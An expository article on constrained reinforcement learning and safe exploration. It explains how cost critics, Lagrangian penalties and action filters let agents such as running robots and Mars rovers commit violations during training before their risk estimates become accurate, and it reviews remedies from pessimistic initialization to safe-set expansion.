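# Constraint violations during training, before a reinforcement learning agent's cost critic is accurate

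## Constrained reinforcement learning, the cost critic and safety during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost that marks harm or danger, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Usually nobody can tell the agent beforehand which actions lead to harm, so it has to find out, and the simplest way is by causing harm. An agent that is safe by the end of training can therefore have done a good deal of damage during it.

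AI safety researchers call this the problem of safe exploration. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The robot's objective may be correct in such a case, and the harm comes from acting on too little data. They also pointed out that common exploration rules are not designed to avoid danger, since some pick actions at random and others treat anything the agent has not yet tried as promising.

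### States, actions, rewards and costs

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) includes the example of a four-legged robot learning to run. At each time step, the robot is in a state s, which includes its joint angles, speed and tilt. It takes an action a, a set of motor commands, which leads to a next state s′ with a probability that the agent does not know. It chooses actions using its policy π, which gives a probability to each action in each state. The reward r might be forward speed, and the cost c might be 1 if the robot has fallen over and 0 otherwise.

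A policy's return is the total reward it can expect over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance might do, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Putting costs in place of rewards gives the expected total cost, J_C(π). A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a decision problem with both quantities and a limit d on the second:

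maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) takes this framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book and allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. The policies that satisfy every limit form the feasible set, and the task is to find the best policy in it.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons not to handle safety by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each fall. First, the designer can't know before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Second, a fixed penalty does not address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. In a CMDP, the designer specifies the acceptable outcome and the algorithm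 works out how heavily to weigh falls against reward.

The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than the word "constraint" suggests. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing such algorithms, a policy counts as safe if its total cost per episode (one attempt at the task, from start to reset) stays below 25. On a task with a speed limit, a robot can speed for part of every episode and still pass. For the running robot, if a fall ends the episode, the total cost of an episode is either 0 or 1, and without discounting the expected total is the probability of falling. A limit of d = 0.01 then permits, on average, one fall in a hundred episodes.

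Researchers use "violation" for two different events: entering a forbidden state, such as a fall, and exceeding the cost limit. A robot that falls once in two hundred episodes commits a violation in the first sense but not in the second. The number of violations a study reports therefore depends heavily on which event it counts.

### The cost critic

The cost signal on its own arrives too late to prevent a violation. A robot that has tipped past its balance point still has a cost of 0, though there may be no action that can keep it from falling. The agent needs a forecast, which the cost critic provides. This learned function, Q(s,a), predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Many papers call it a safety critic.

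One might think of training an ordinary classifier to label states as safe or unsafe. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, observe that this would work for a single time step, but that predicting a failure further ahead means reasoning over the steps in between. The critic does this with an equation that ties its value now to its value one step later. For a binary failure signal that ends the episode, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, write it as

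Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

The first term, c, is 1 if s is already a failure state and 0 if not. At a failure, the factor (1 − c) is 0 and cancels everything it multiplies, so Q is exactly 1. This factor reflects the assumption that the episode ends at a failure. Without it, the critic would keep adding costs after the failure, and its output would no longer lie between 0 and 1.

If the robot is still upright, c is 0 and only the second part remains. In that part, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there, so Q(s′,a′) is the risk one step from now. The E averages over s′ and a′ because both are random. Suppose a leap has a 20% chance of ending in an immediate fall and an 80% chance of landing the robot in a stance from which the risk is 0.05. With γ = 1, the risk of the leap is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

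When the discount factor γ equals 1, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note, Q is the probability that a violation will eventually happen. Most implementations set γ lower, which discounts distant failures. At γ = 0.95, a fall that is certain to come in ten steps has a value of about 0.60, and one certain to come in fifty steps has a value of about 0.08. A designer who reads Q as a plain probability and rejects every action with a value above 0.1 will therefore allow the action that leads to a fall in fifty steps, even if the critic is perfectly accurate.

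In practice the algorithm can't compute the average, because the transition probabilities are unknown. Instead, it stores the agent's experience as records of state, action, next state and cost. For each record, it computes the right-hand side of the equation using the next state that actually occurred, then adjusts the critic, normally a neural network, to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. The right-hand side, or target, includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and early in training the estimate may be badly wrong.

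Q also depends on the agent's policy. The same leap is riskier for a robot that lands clumsily than for one that has learned to catch itself, so the critic's target, the correct value of Q(s,a), changes as the agent learns.

### The critic as a penalty and as a filter

Algorithms put the critic to work in two places. One is the policy update, the step in which the algorithm changes the policy to make good actions more likely. With a reward critic Q_r and a cost critic Q_c, a common form of the update pushes the policy towards actions that maximize

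Q_r(s,a) − λ Q_c(s,a)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of predicted cost. The algorithm raises λ while the agent's cost is above the limit d and lowers it, but never below zero, while the cost is below the limit.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine increases until the car meets that rate.

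A Lagrangian method raises the penalty in response to collisions that have already happened. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the intermediate policies often violate the constraint, and that the multiplier's updates inherently produce overshoot and oscillation. The proofs that these methods converge to a safe policy depend on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which implies that the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns practitioners that a Lagrangian method, though useful for keeping expected cost within bounds, is no substitute for a hard safeguard on a physical machine.

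The other place is execution, where an action filter checks each action the policy proposes before the agent carries it out, and passes it only if Q(s,a) ≤ ε for a risk threshold ε. Methods differ in what they do with a rejected action. Srinivasan and colleagues set its probability to zero, so the policy chooses only among actions that pass. Thananjeyan and colleagues hand control to a second policy whose only purpose is to reduce the predicted risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw again from the same policy, up to 100 times. If nothing passes, they execute the candidate with the lowest predicted risk, even though it is above the threshold, because the robot has to do something.

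Unlike a penalty, a filter can stop a bad action the first time the policy proposes it. But filtering doesn't necessarily make the policy itself safer, so the agent may take those bad actions if the filter is later removed. The two uses of the critic are easy to combine. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' algorithm, the critic enters the policy update through a multiplier and also screens actions during data collection.

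The penalty and the filter both depend on the critic's risk estimates. If the critic estimates a risk near zero for every action, the penalty is negligible whatever the multiplier, and the filter allows every action. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that their own method keeps the agent away from likely violations if the critic is correct and the second policy does lower the risk.

### A safe policy at the end, and the failures on the way

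Suppose two laboratories train identical running robots for 10,000 episodes each, with a limit of one fall per hundred episodes. Both end up with the same policy, under which the robot falls about once per thousand episodes. The first robot fell 5 times during training. The second fell 500 times, including 400 times in its first 1,000 episodes, which is forty times the permitted rate.

The finished policies have equal final-policy safety, meaning that each meets the constraint at the end of training. Their training runs differ by a factor of a hundred in training violations, the count of all violations from the first interaction with the environment to the end of learning. Testing only the finished policies does not reveal this difference.

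The CMDP formula above doesn't distinguish the two runs either, because it describes the policy one wants to end up with. Stooke and colleagues set a stricter problem beside it. If training produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_k, the goal is to maximize the return of the last one subject to

J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every m from 0 to k

The second robot clearly fails this test. The first may fail it too, since five falls in the first twenty episodes would also suggest an early policy well over the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states the reasoning behind the stricter version, which is that poor performance is tolerable during learning but safety has to hold in every episode.

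According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy, which can miss violations during training. On one simulated task with a humanoid robot, Tomilin and colleagues found that all but one of the constrained methods they compared exceeded the cost limit during training, though all of them satisfied it at the end.

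Whether these failures matter depends on where they happen. In a simulator, the 495 extra falls use some computing time, and a researcher who wants only the finished policy can reasonably ignore them. Ray and colleagues make this point, and add that simulators have made possible most of what reinforcement learning has achieved. With a physical robot, one bad fall can do enough damage to prevent further attempts. Repeated milder failures also delay training. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a robot that tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge. The robot then collects no data until a person has wiped up the milk and replaced the carton. A factory arm that flails about at the start of training, as in OpenAI's example, may hit someone standing nearby, and no final policy, however good, makes up for that.

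Some ways around the problem don't involve a critic. A factory can put a barrier around a robot arm, and engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it is too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that such measures work well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubt that they will be enough for an agent running a power grid. They also recommend exploring in simulation as much as possible, but expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary because simulators can't perfectly capture every complex situation.

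An agent that has to learn online may be unable to avoid failure entirely. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that if the environment supplies only a binary failure signal and all learning takes place online, the agent must fail a few times because it has no other way to learn what failure is. The argument holds only under those conditions. An agent can also start with other information, such as records of earlier failures or a policy already known to be safe, but someone must first have collected those records or established that the policy was safe.

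## Why violations occur before the cost critic is accurate

If an agent starts without such information, its cost critic usually underestimates risk and can continue to do so even after many failures. The cost signal, the way the critic learns from it, and the way the agent uses the critic's output all contribute to this.

### A signal that comes only with the failure

A robot that has stayed upright for 10,000 steps has 10,000 records with a cost of 0. A critic that outputs 0 for every state and action fits all of them perfectly, so its training error is zero even if its predictions for untried actions are wrong. The robot has never attempted a leap, so the critic can't learn from these records which leaps would end in a fall.

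Training several critics from different random starting points and measuring their disagreement may underestimate this uncertainty. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) uses such an ensemble on simulated walking robots and points out that the critics' estimates bunch together when the safety signal is binary and failures are rare. If all the critics have fitted the same zeros, they may well all estimate a risk near zero, and a safety margin proportional to their disagreement is then close to zero.

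A designer can sometimes replace the binary signal with a graded one. In one experiment in *AutoCost* (2023), the cost is how much closer the agent moved to the nearest hazard in the last step, so the agent incurs a cost before it hits anything. Constrained Policy Optimization then quickly reached a policy with no violations, but it earned less reward, since this cost also penalizes harmless steps towards a hazard. This approach also requires a way to measure the distance to the nearest hazard.

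For many tasks, nobody can easily measure how close the agent is to a violation. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) work with a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag without spilling it. A person can easily label a camera image "spilled" or "not spilled", but can't easily put a number on how close the bag is to spilling. Binary labels can still cause problems after training. Nakamura and colleagues use a function similar to the cost critic, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure under the best possible control. On a simulated car, with a perfect model of the car's motion, the function they derived from binary labels gave similarly high safety values to every action they sampled. A smoother function rated about half of those actions as less safe. They obtain the smoother function from the same labels by penalizing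 abrupt changes during training.

Labels can be coarser still, with only one for a whole episode. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads that label over the episode's steps as costs that add up to the same total. The same policies therefore satisfy the constraint, and the critic has a cost to learn from at each step. The method works on stored data, which must already include unsafe episodes.

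Tomilin and colleagues found two navigation tasks on which every algorithm in their benchmark noticeably exceeded the cost limit during training. They attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also starts the other tasks without knowing which behaviours are unsafe. The agent needs fewer failures to discover them if its critic learns faster from each one.

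### Twenty fatal actions and eighty falls

Suppose the critic is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. All entries start at 0, the discount factor is 1, and the action filter has a risk threshold of 0.3. One action is fatal, meaning that it always leads straight to a fall. Each time the agent takes it, the target is 1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the algorithm moves the entry a tenth of the way from its current value to the target. After k falls the entry is

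Q = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

which comes to 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.34 after one, two, three and four falls. The filter therefore blocks the action only after the fourth fall. If there are twenty such actions, if a fall from one of them leaves the other entries unchanged, and if the policy keeps proposing each action until the filter blocks it, the agent falls 80 times. (With entries that start at 1, the filter would block all twenty from the outset, along with every safe action.)

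Lowering the threshold to 0.1 halves the total to 40 falls. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the original threshold, one fall is enough to block an action, and the total is 20. But a single unlucky fall then also blocks an action that is nearly always safe, and the entry can't be corrected because the agent no longer takes that action. Without generalization, no setting brings the total below 20, because each entry stays at 0 until the agent has taken that action and fallen.

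The four updates in this example need not come from four falls. An algorithm that stores the first fall and replays it three more times reaches 0.34 without a second fall. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms store records in a replay buffer, but they usually draw from it at random. If the buffer holds 100,000 records and only one is a fall, about one in 390 batches of 256 records will contain it, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

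### One step back per update

A robot's mistake often comes some time before its fall. For example, a leap might tip the robot past its balance point, so that one step later it falls whatever it does. The filter therefore needs to block the leap, but bootstrapping only moves the critic's cost estimate for the leap towards its estimate for the next action, which is still too low.

If the algorithm updates each entry once per episode, in the order the steps occur, the leap's entry is still 0 after the first fall. It is 0.01 after the second and passes 0.3 only after the eleventh. With one more step between the leap and the fall, the robot falls 20 times before the filter blocks the leap.

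*RUDDER* (2018) shows that when rewards are delayed, one-step updates carry information back by one step per episode and shrink exponentially with the delay. The same mathematics applies to costs. An algorithm can avoid the wait by processing each episode from end to start, an approach that *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts with one-step updates. Lee, Choi and Chung (2018) use this approach in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*. On 49 Atari games, their method matched the mean score of DQN, a standard algorithm, with 5% of the samples and its median score with 10%.

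Backward order alone is not enough. In the leap example, one backward pass per fall reduces the number of falls only from eleven to ten, because each update still covers only a tenth of the gap. Most of the delay comes from the small learning rate, and the algorithm has to replay each fall several times to make up for it.

### Arbitrary starting values and generalization

A designer chooses the starting values of a table, but those of a neural network are largely accidental. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* that common ways of initialising a network's weights give value estimates around zero. When rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so a reward critic starts out pessimistic. A cost critic that starts near zero is optimistic, because zero is the correct estimate for a perfectly safe action.

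Initial estimates of zero also affect exploration in opposite ways for reward and cost. Rashid and colleagues describe an agent with two rewarding actions, both with estimates of zero. Whichever action the agent tries first gains a higher estimate, so a greedy agent repeats it forever. If an agent instead avoids predicted cost, a fall raises the cost estimate for the action that caused it, and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried, including the remaining fatal ones.

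Some cost critics pass their output through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1 and turns a raw output near zero into an estimate near 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, such a critic would at first block every action. Neither starting value is based on evidence about the environment.

Unlike a table, a network also changes its estimates for actions the agent hasn't taken, because all its estimates depend on the same weights. This can prevent many failures. Suppose that in the example with twenty fatal actions, each fall also moves the estimates for the other nineteen 5% of the way to 1. The filter then blocks all twenty after 7 falls instead of 80.

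But the network also generalizes from safe experience. For example, a leap that the filter has just blocked, at an estimate of 0.34, may resemble a small hop that the robot performs safely all day. If each safe hop lowers the leap's estimate by 5%, three hops bring it below 0.3 and the filter allows the leap again. This can happen often, because safe steps usually far outnumber falls. Conversely, a fall from a leap can raise the estimates for harmless hops until the filter blocks them.

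It is hard to predict which of these will happen. In a small regression experiment, Rashid and colleagues set ten networks to start with high outputs and trained them all on the same few points. Away from those points, the networks' outputs differed widely and did not reliably stay high, which makes it harder to make a network cautious just by choosing its starting values.

### The agent selects the underestimated actions

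The critic's errors can fall on any action, but the agent chooses actions with a low predicted cost more often. Some of these have a low predicted cost only because the critic underestimates their true cost.

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true risk of 0.2, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.1 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is 0.1. A policy that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk will then choose an action with a predicted risk of 0.1 and a true risk of 0.2. A filter with a threshold of 0.15 should reject all ten actions, but on average it passes five.

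Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule. If the estimate for each action is the true cost plus noise that averages to zero, then

E[ minₐ ( Q_c(s,a) + noise ) ] ≤ minₐ Q_c(s,a)

Bootstrapping then spreads the error, because the underestimate becomes part of the target for the preceding action. Wu and colleagues checked this on SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian algorithm that learns from stored experience. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes at a time to measure its true cost and compared it with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost on both example tasks, and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the same bias in two other constrained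 algorithms.

This kind of error does less harm in a reward critic. If the critic underestimates every action by the same amount, the order of the actions is unchanged and the agent still picks the best one. A cost critic's estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a limit. Wu and colleagues point out that when the true cost is above the limit but the estimate is below it, the algorithm lowers the Lagrange multiplier instead of raising it.

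Training corrects the critic's errors fastest when they cause violations. If the critic underestimates an action's risk, the agent takes the action and eventually commits a violation, which provides the data to correct the estimate. The agent collects no such data on actions that a filter blocks because the critic overestimates their risk.

### The safety paradox

The critic does not necessarily become steadily more accurate as data accumulate, because a policy that improves also stops producing failures, which leaves the critic with less to learn from. Nakamura and colleagues encountered this problem with their bag-lifting arm. They found that a critic trained only on the actions of a cautious policy, which might never grasp the bag, gave poor estimates for the actions needed to do the task.

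A safer policy produces fewer violating samples, which makes the safety estimate less accurate, and the less accurate estimate makes the policy less safe. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. The paper contrasts it with the problem of sparse rewards, where an agent that starts to succeed gets more rewards to learn from.

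Their analysis uses a safety estimate very close to the discounted cost critic. For a state x and policy π, let N be the number of steps until the first violation. The quantity to estimate is

F(x) = E[ γᴺ ]

which is near 1 if a violation is imminent and near 0 if it is far off. The first theorem assumes that one estimates F by running K independent trajectories from x and averaging γᴺ over them. If N has a finite mean μ and a finite variance σ², then

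expected relative error ≤ |ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ

Both terms grow with the spread of N, and the second also grows with its mean, μ. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises. The second theorem shows that the variance of N, σ², is at least as large for the safer of two policies, meaning the one less likely to move closer to a violation at the next step.

The second theorem needs several assumptions:

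- There is a continuous measure of distance to violation, and it changes by no more than a fixed amount in one step.
- The state is far enough from violation, and the time the agent takes over the first stretch of the way is only weakly correlated with the time it takes over the rest.
- A violation is possible from the state under both policies, and each policy has at least an even chance of moving closer to violation at every step.

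The last condition is the most restrictive. Yang and colleagues include it so that a violation happens within a finite time, but it excludes policies that mostly move away from danger, as a safe policy normally should.

A random walk makes the argument concrete. An agent starts ten steps from a cliff and at each step moves towards it with probability p and away from it otherwise. At p = 0.9 the agent takes 12.5 steps on average to reach the edge, with a standard deviation of 2.7. At p = 0.6, which is the safer policy, it takes 50 steps with a standard deviation of 35. (Yang and colleagues use the same kind of walk, but their formula has the variance growing with the square of the distance. For a sum of independent stages it grows in proportion to the distance. The effect is then weaker but has the same direction.)

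With 256 trajectories and γ = 0.97, the cost discount factor in the paper's experiments, the bound on the relative error rises from about 1.5% for the riskier policy to more than 500% for the safer one. The standard error of the estimate, calculated directly for this walk, rises only from about 0.5% to about 4%. The bound is so loose because its second term doesn't depend on K, the number of trajectories. That term stays the same as K grows, although the error of an average of independent samples shrinks towards zero.

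The theorem is about relative error, which can grow while absolute error shrinks. Someone who estimates a robot's probability of falling from 10,000 episodes will typically be off by 3% of the true value if that value is 0.1, and by 32% if it is 0.001, but the absolute error falls from about 0.003 to 0.0003. An action filter compares the estimate with a fixed threshold, so its decisions depend on the absolute error. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a safer policy makes the critic less useful. Yang and colleagues argue, less formally, that the result extends to bootstrapped critics, but their experiments are better evidence.

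### A second policy that seeks violations

The proposed remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, trains two policies. The primal policy is trained to earn reward while staying safe, and the dual policy is trained to violate the constraint. The algorithm keeps a running average of the share of states with a predicted risk of at most 0.1. When that average exceeds 95%, the dual policy starts collecting half of the samples. The total number of samples stays the same as for other algorithms.

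Data from the dual policy would distort the primal policy's critic, because the two policies behave differently. The algorithm therefore uses importance sampling, which weights each record by how much more or less likely the primal policy was to produce it than the dual policy was. It also limits how much the two policies can differ, because the weights would otherwise collapse towards zero. In the navigation tasks, the resulting dual policy follows roughly the same route as the primal policy but cuts through the hazards that the primal policy avoids.

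Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five runs of 2 million steps on each. They compared it with a version that has no dual policy, SAC-FPI, which follows the framework of *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Cost here is the average number of violating steps per episode. These are some of their results for the last tenth of training:

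| Task | SAC-Lag: cost / return | SAC-FPI, no dual policy: cost / return | SAC-FDPI, with dual policy: cost / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.09 / 14.7 | 0.61 / 26.5 | 0.09 / 25.8 |
| PointPush | 2.27 / 14.5 | 0.78 / 19.1 | 0.44 / 22.7 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 0.10 / 5,213 | 0.09 / 5,351 | 0.01 / 5,270 |
| SafetyHopper | 84.39 / 1,585 | 2.23 / 2,948 | 0.33 / 3,119 |

The difference on PointPush is well within the variation between runs. Over all 14 tasks, though, the version with the dual policy had the lowest average cost of the algorithms Yang and colleagues compared, and its return was close to the highest. Without the dual policy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the replay buffer on nearly every task, and the cost still spiked late in training. They also compared the critic's estimates with actual outcomes on 100,000 states in each of four tasks, and the errors were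 much more widely spread without the dual policy. This comparison supports the paradox more directly than the theorem does, because it measures the error itself in a bootstrapped neural network.

More violations helped only up to a point. On eight of the tasks, activating the dual policy at a 90% share of low-risk states gave a slightly lower average cost than activating it at 95%. Activating it at 50% gave a cost several times higher, mostly because of one task. Yang and colleagues suspect the data had drifted too far from the primal policy's behaviour.

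The costs in the table almost certainly leave out the dual policy's own violations. Yang and colleagues define cost per episode but do not specify which policy's episodes they count. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a running task, they report a cost of 0.00 for the last tenth of training, which would hardly be possible if the figure included a policy whose objective is to cause violations.

The replay buffer gives a better estimate of total violations during training. It holds 2 million records and each run lasts 2 million steps, so nothing is discarded, and near the end of a run the share of violating samples in the buffer is close to the share for all of training. With the dual policy, this share was about ten times higher on most tasks. If 0.5% of samples are violations without the dual policy, a run has 10,000 violating steps, compared with about 100,000 with it. The method makes the final policy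 safer by adding many violations during training.

Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators and aim only for a safe policy at convergence. For an agent that learns in the real world, they recommend adding techniques that confine violations to a model of the environment. Nakamura and colleagues train their critic inside a learned model, with data from a task policy and a safety policy, so the critic can learn from simulated spills. They still needed recordings of a real robot to build that model and label failures.

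## Starting from the assumption that untried actions are unsafe

If the cost critic's estimates start near zero, the agent has to learn about each danger by failing. Pessimistic initialization instead starts the estimates high, so that the filter blocks every action until experience shows it to be safe. It mirrors an older technique for rewards, optimistic initialization, which *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) describes as setting value estimates higher than the true values are likely to be. Every untried action then looks promising, so the agent tries it, and the estimate falls if the result is disappointing. High cost estimates don't get corrected this way, because the agent avoids the actions that have them.

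Machado and colleagues also point out that the designer must know the scale of the rewards in advance. This is easy for a critic that predicts a probability of failure, because the highest possible value is 1. The highest possible value is 100 if the critic adds up a cost of at most 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99.

### Estimates that start at 1

The table from the earlier example has a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 1 and a risk threshold of 0.3. If every entry starts at 1, the number of falls drops from 80 to 0, but only because the filter blocks every action, including standing still.

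Suppose a supervisor overrides the filter and lets the agent try a safe action that ends the episode without a fall. The target is 0, and after k such trials the entry is

Q = 0.9ᵏ

which is 0.31 after eleven trials and 0.28 after twelve. The filter therefore allows the action after 12 harmless trials.

Most actions don't end the episode, though. Their target is the estimate for the next action, and if that is still 1, the update moves the entry from 1 to 1. With a discount factor of 1, a table full of ones satisfies the critic's equation exactly at every harmless step, so the agent could walk safely for a year without changing a single entry. (A lower discount factor does let the estimates drift down. At 0.95, an action that always leads back to the same state, where the agent repeats it, passes the filter after 241 trials.)

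The first estimates to fall must be for actions that lead directly to something the critic already rates as safe. Suppose an episode consists of three safe actions and then ends harmlessly, and the algorithm updates each action's estimate once per episode, in the order the actions occur. The last action passes the filter after 12 episodes, the middle one after 24 and the first after 36.

All of this assumes that somebody lets the agent try blocked actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' fallback rule would do so automatically, because it executes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk when none passes the filter. In a state with twenty fatal actions and twenty that end the episode safely, all estimates are tied at 1, so the agent picks at random. On average it falls once before it finds a safe action. That action's estimate drops to 0.9, now the lowest, so the agent repeats it until it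 passes the filter. An average of one fall is far better than 80, but the agent never tries the other nineteen safe actions.

To permit those nineteen without risking a violation on each, the critic has to estimate the costs of untried actions from those the agent has tried. Unlike a table, a neural network does this, but its estimates don't keep untried actions blocked.

### Why high starting values fade in a neural network

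A designer can easily make a network start with high outputs by setting the bias of its final layer, a constant added to every output, to a high value. But training changes this constant along with all the other weights. Suppose the bias starts at 1 and each update on a harmless step moves it 1% of the way to 0. If nothing else raises the estimates for untried actions, they all fall below 0.3 after 120 updates, even for fatal actions. A robot that acts 50 times a second and updates its critic at every step would lose this protection in less than three seconds.

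Rashid and colleagues tested this kind of initialization for rewards. On a chain of 100 states with a distant goal, an agent that received bonuses for visiting rarely seen states could not reliably find the goal. Setting the final bias to 1 helped it a great deal, but the same change had very little effect in a maze that the agent saw as an image.

Their own solution keeps the optimism outside the network, in a bonus that depends on N(s,a), the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. The equivalent for costs would be to filter on

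Q_c(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)ᴹ

where C sets the size of the initial penalty and M how fast it shrinks. With C = 1, M = 1 and a network output of 0, an untried action has a value of 1, and after three trials the value is 0.25. Training on other actions can't erase the penalty, because it depends only on the count. However, an agent with continuous states hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, so the algorithm has to group similar states and count visits to each group. If a group is too broad, a harmless hop and a fatal leap share a count. And since a strict filter still blocks every untried action, the first trials have to come from somewhere else.

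There is little direct evidence on how a cost critic's starting values affect training violations. Recent work mostly introduces pessimism elsewhere. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add an extra cost in regions that resemble them, which can help only after the agent has reached an unsafe state. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) puts the pessimism in the training loss, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* puts it in an upper bound on the future cost of a policy already known to be safe.

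Some researchers think constrained agents are already too cautious. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a separate exploration policy, which can take an action if an optimistic estimate of its cost is below the limit. The aim is to reach rewarding states that a conservative agent would miss.

### Expanding a known safe set

An algorithm keeps treating untried actions as unsafe if it decides which actions to allow using an explicit assumption about how quickly safety can change from one state to the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces such an algorithm, SafeMDP, and tests it on the example of a rover exploring Mars.

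Each state s has a safety value r(s), which the agent doesn't know but can measure with some noise when it visits s. The state is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent starts in a seed set, a small group of states that the designer knows to be safe, and the agent can move freely among them. The algorithm treats every other state as unsafe until it can show otherwise.

To do so it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every state, including states the agent hasn't visited. The standard deviation is small near measured states and grows with distance from them. Subtracting a multiple of it from the best estimate gives a lower bound l(s). The algorithm also assumes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the safety value can change per unit of distance d. A new state s qualifies as safe if some state s′ in the current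 safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s,s′) ≥ h

Suppose h is 0, L is 0.1 per metre and the lower bound at the rover's starting point is 0.5. Every point within 5 metres then counts as safe, although the rover has measured only the starting point. If it drives to the edge of that circle and finds a lower bound of 0.2, it can extend the safe set by another 2 metres there. Near a steep slope, the lower bound approaches 0 and the expansion stops.

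A state also has to be reachable from the current safe set, with a safe way back. Otherwise the rover might drive down a gentle slope into a crater it can't climb out of. The algorithm looks at the safe states from which the set might grow and sends the rover to the one whose safety value is most uncertain.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on real elevation data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety threshold at 25° to be cautious. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach without attempting an unsafe action. An agent that explored at random and one that ignored the safety threshold each attempted an unsafe action. A version of SafeMDP that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck.

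They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state. The proof requires a very wide safety margin. For δ = 0.01, the formula puts the lower bound at the hundredth measurement more than 480 standard deviations below the best estimate, even with values for its other quantities that are almost certainly too small. With that margin, the rover would hardly leave its seed set. In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues replaced the formula with a small constant and tuned the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration, so the theorem doesn't cover their encouraging result.

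The method assumes more about the environment than most reinforcement learning does. The agent must know where each action leads, which is roughly true for a rover navigating a map but not for a robot learning to run. The safety value must also be graded, so a binary failure signal is not enough. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) also assumes a continuous safety signal, because an unvisited state is likely to be safe if it is close to a safe state that is itself far from failure.

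Computation is another limit, because the time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however many there are. On a 40-by-40 grid of Mars terrain, this algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe state. One violation is too few to show which method is safer. The paper also reports more certified safe states than the grid has cells, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

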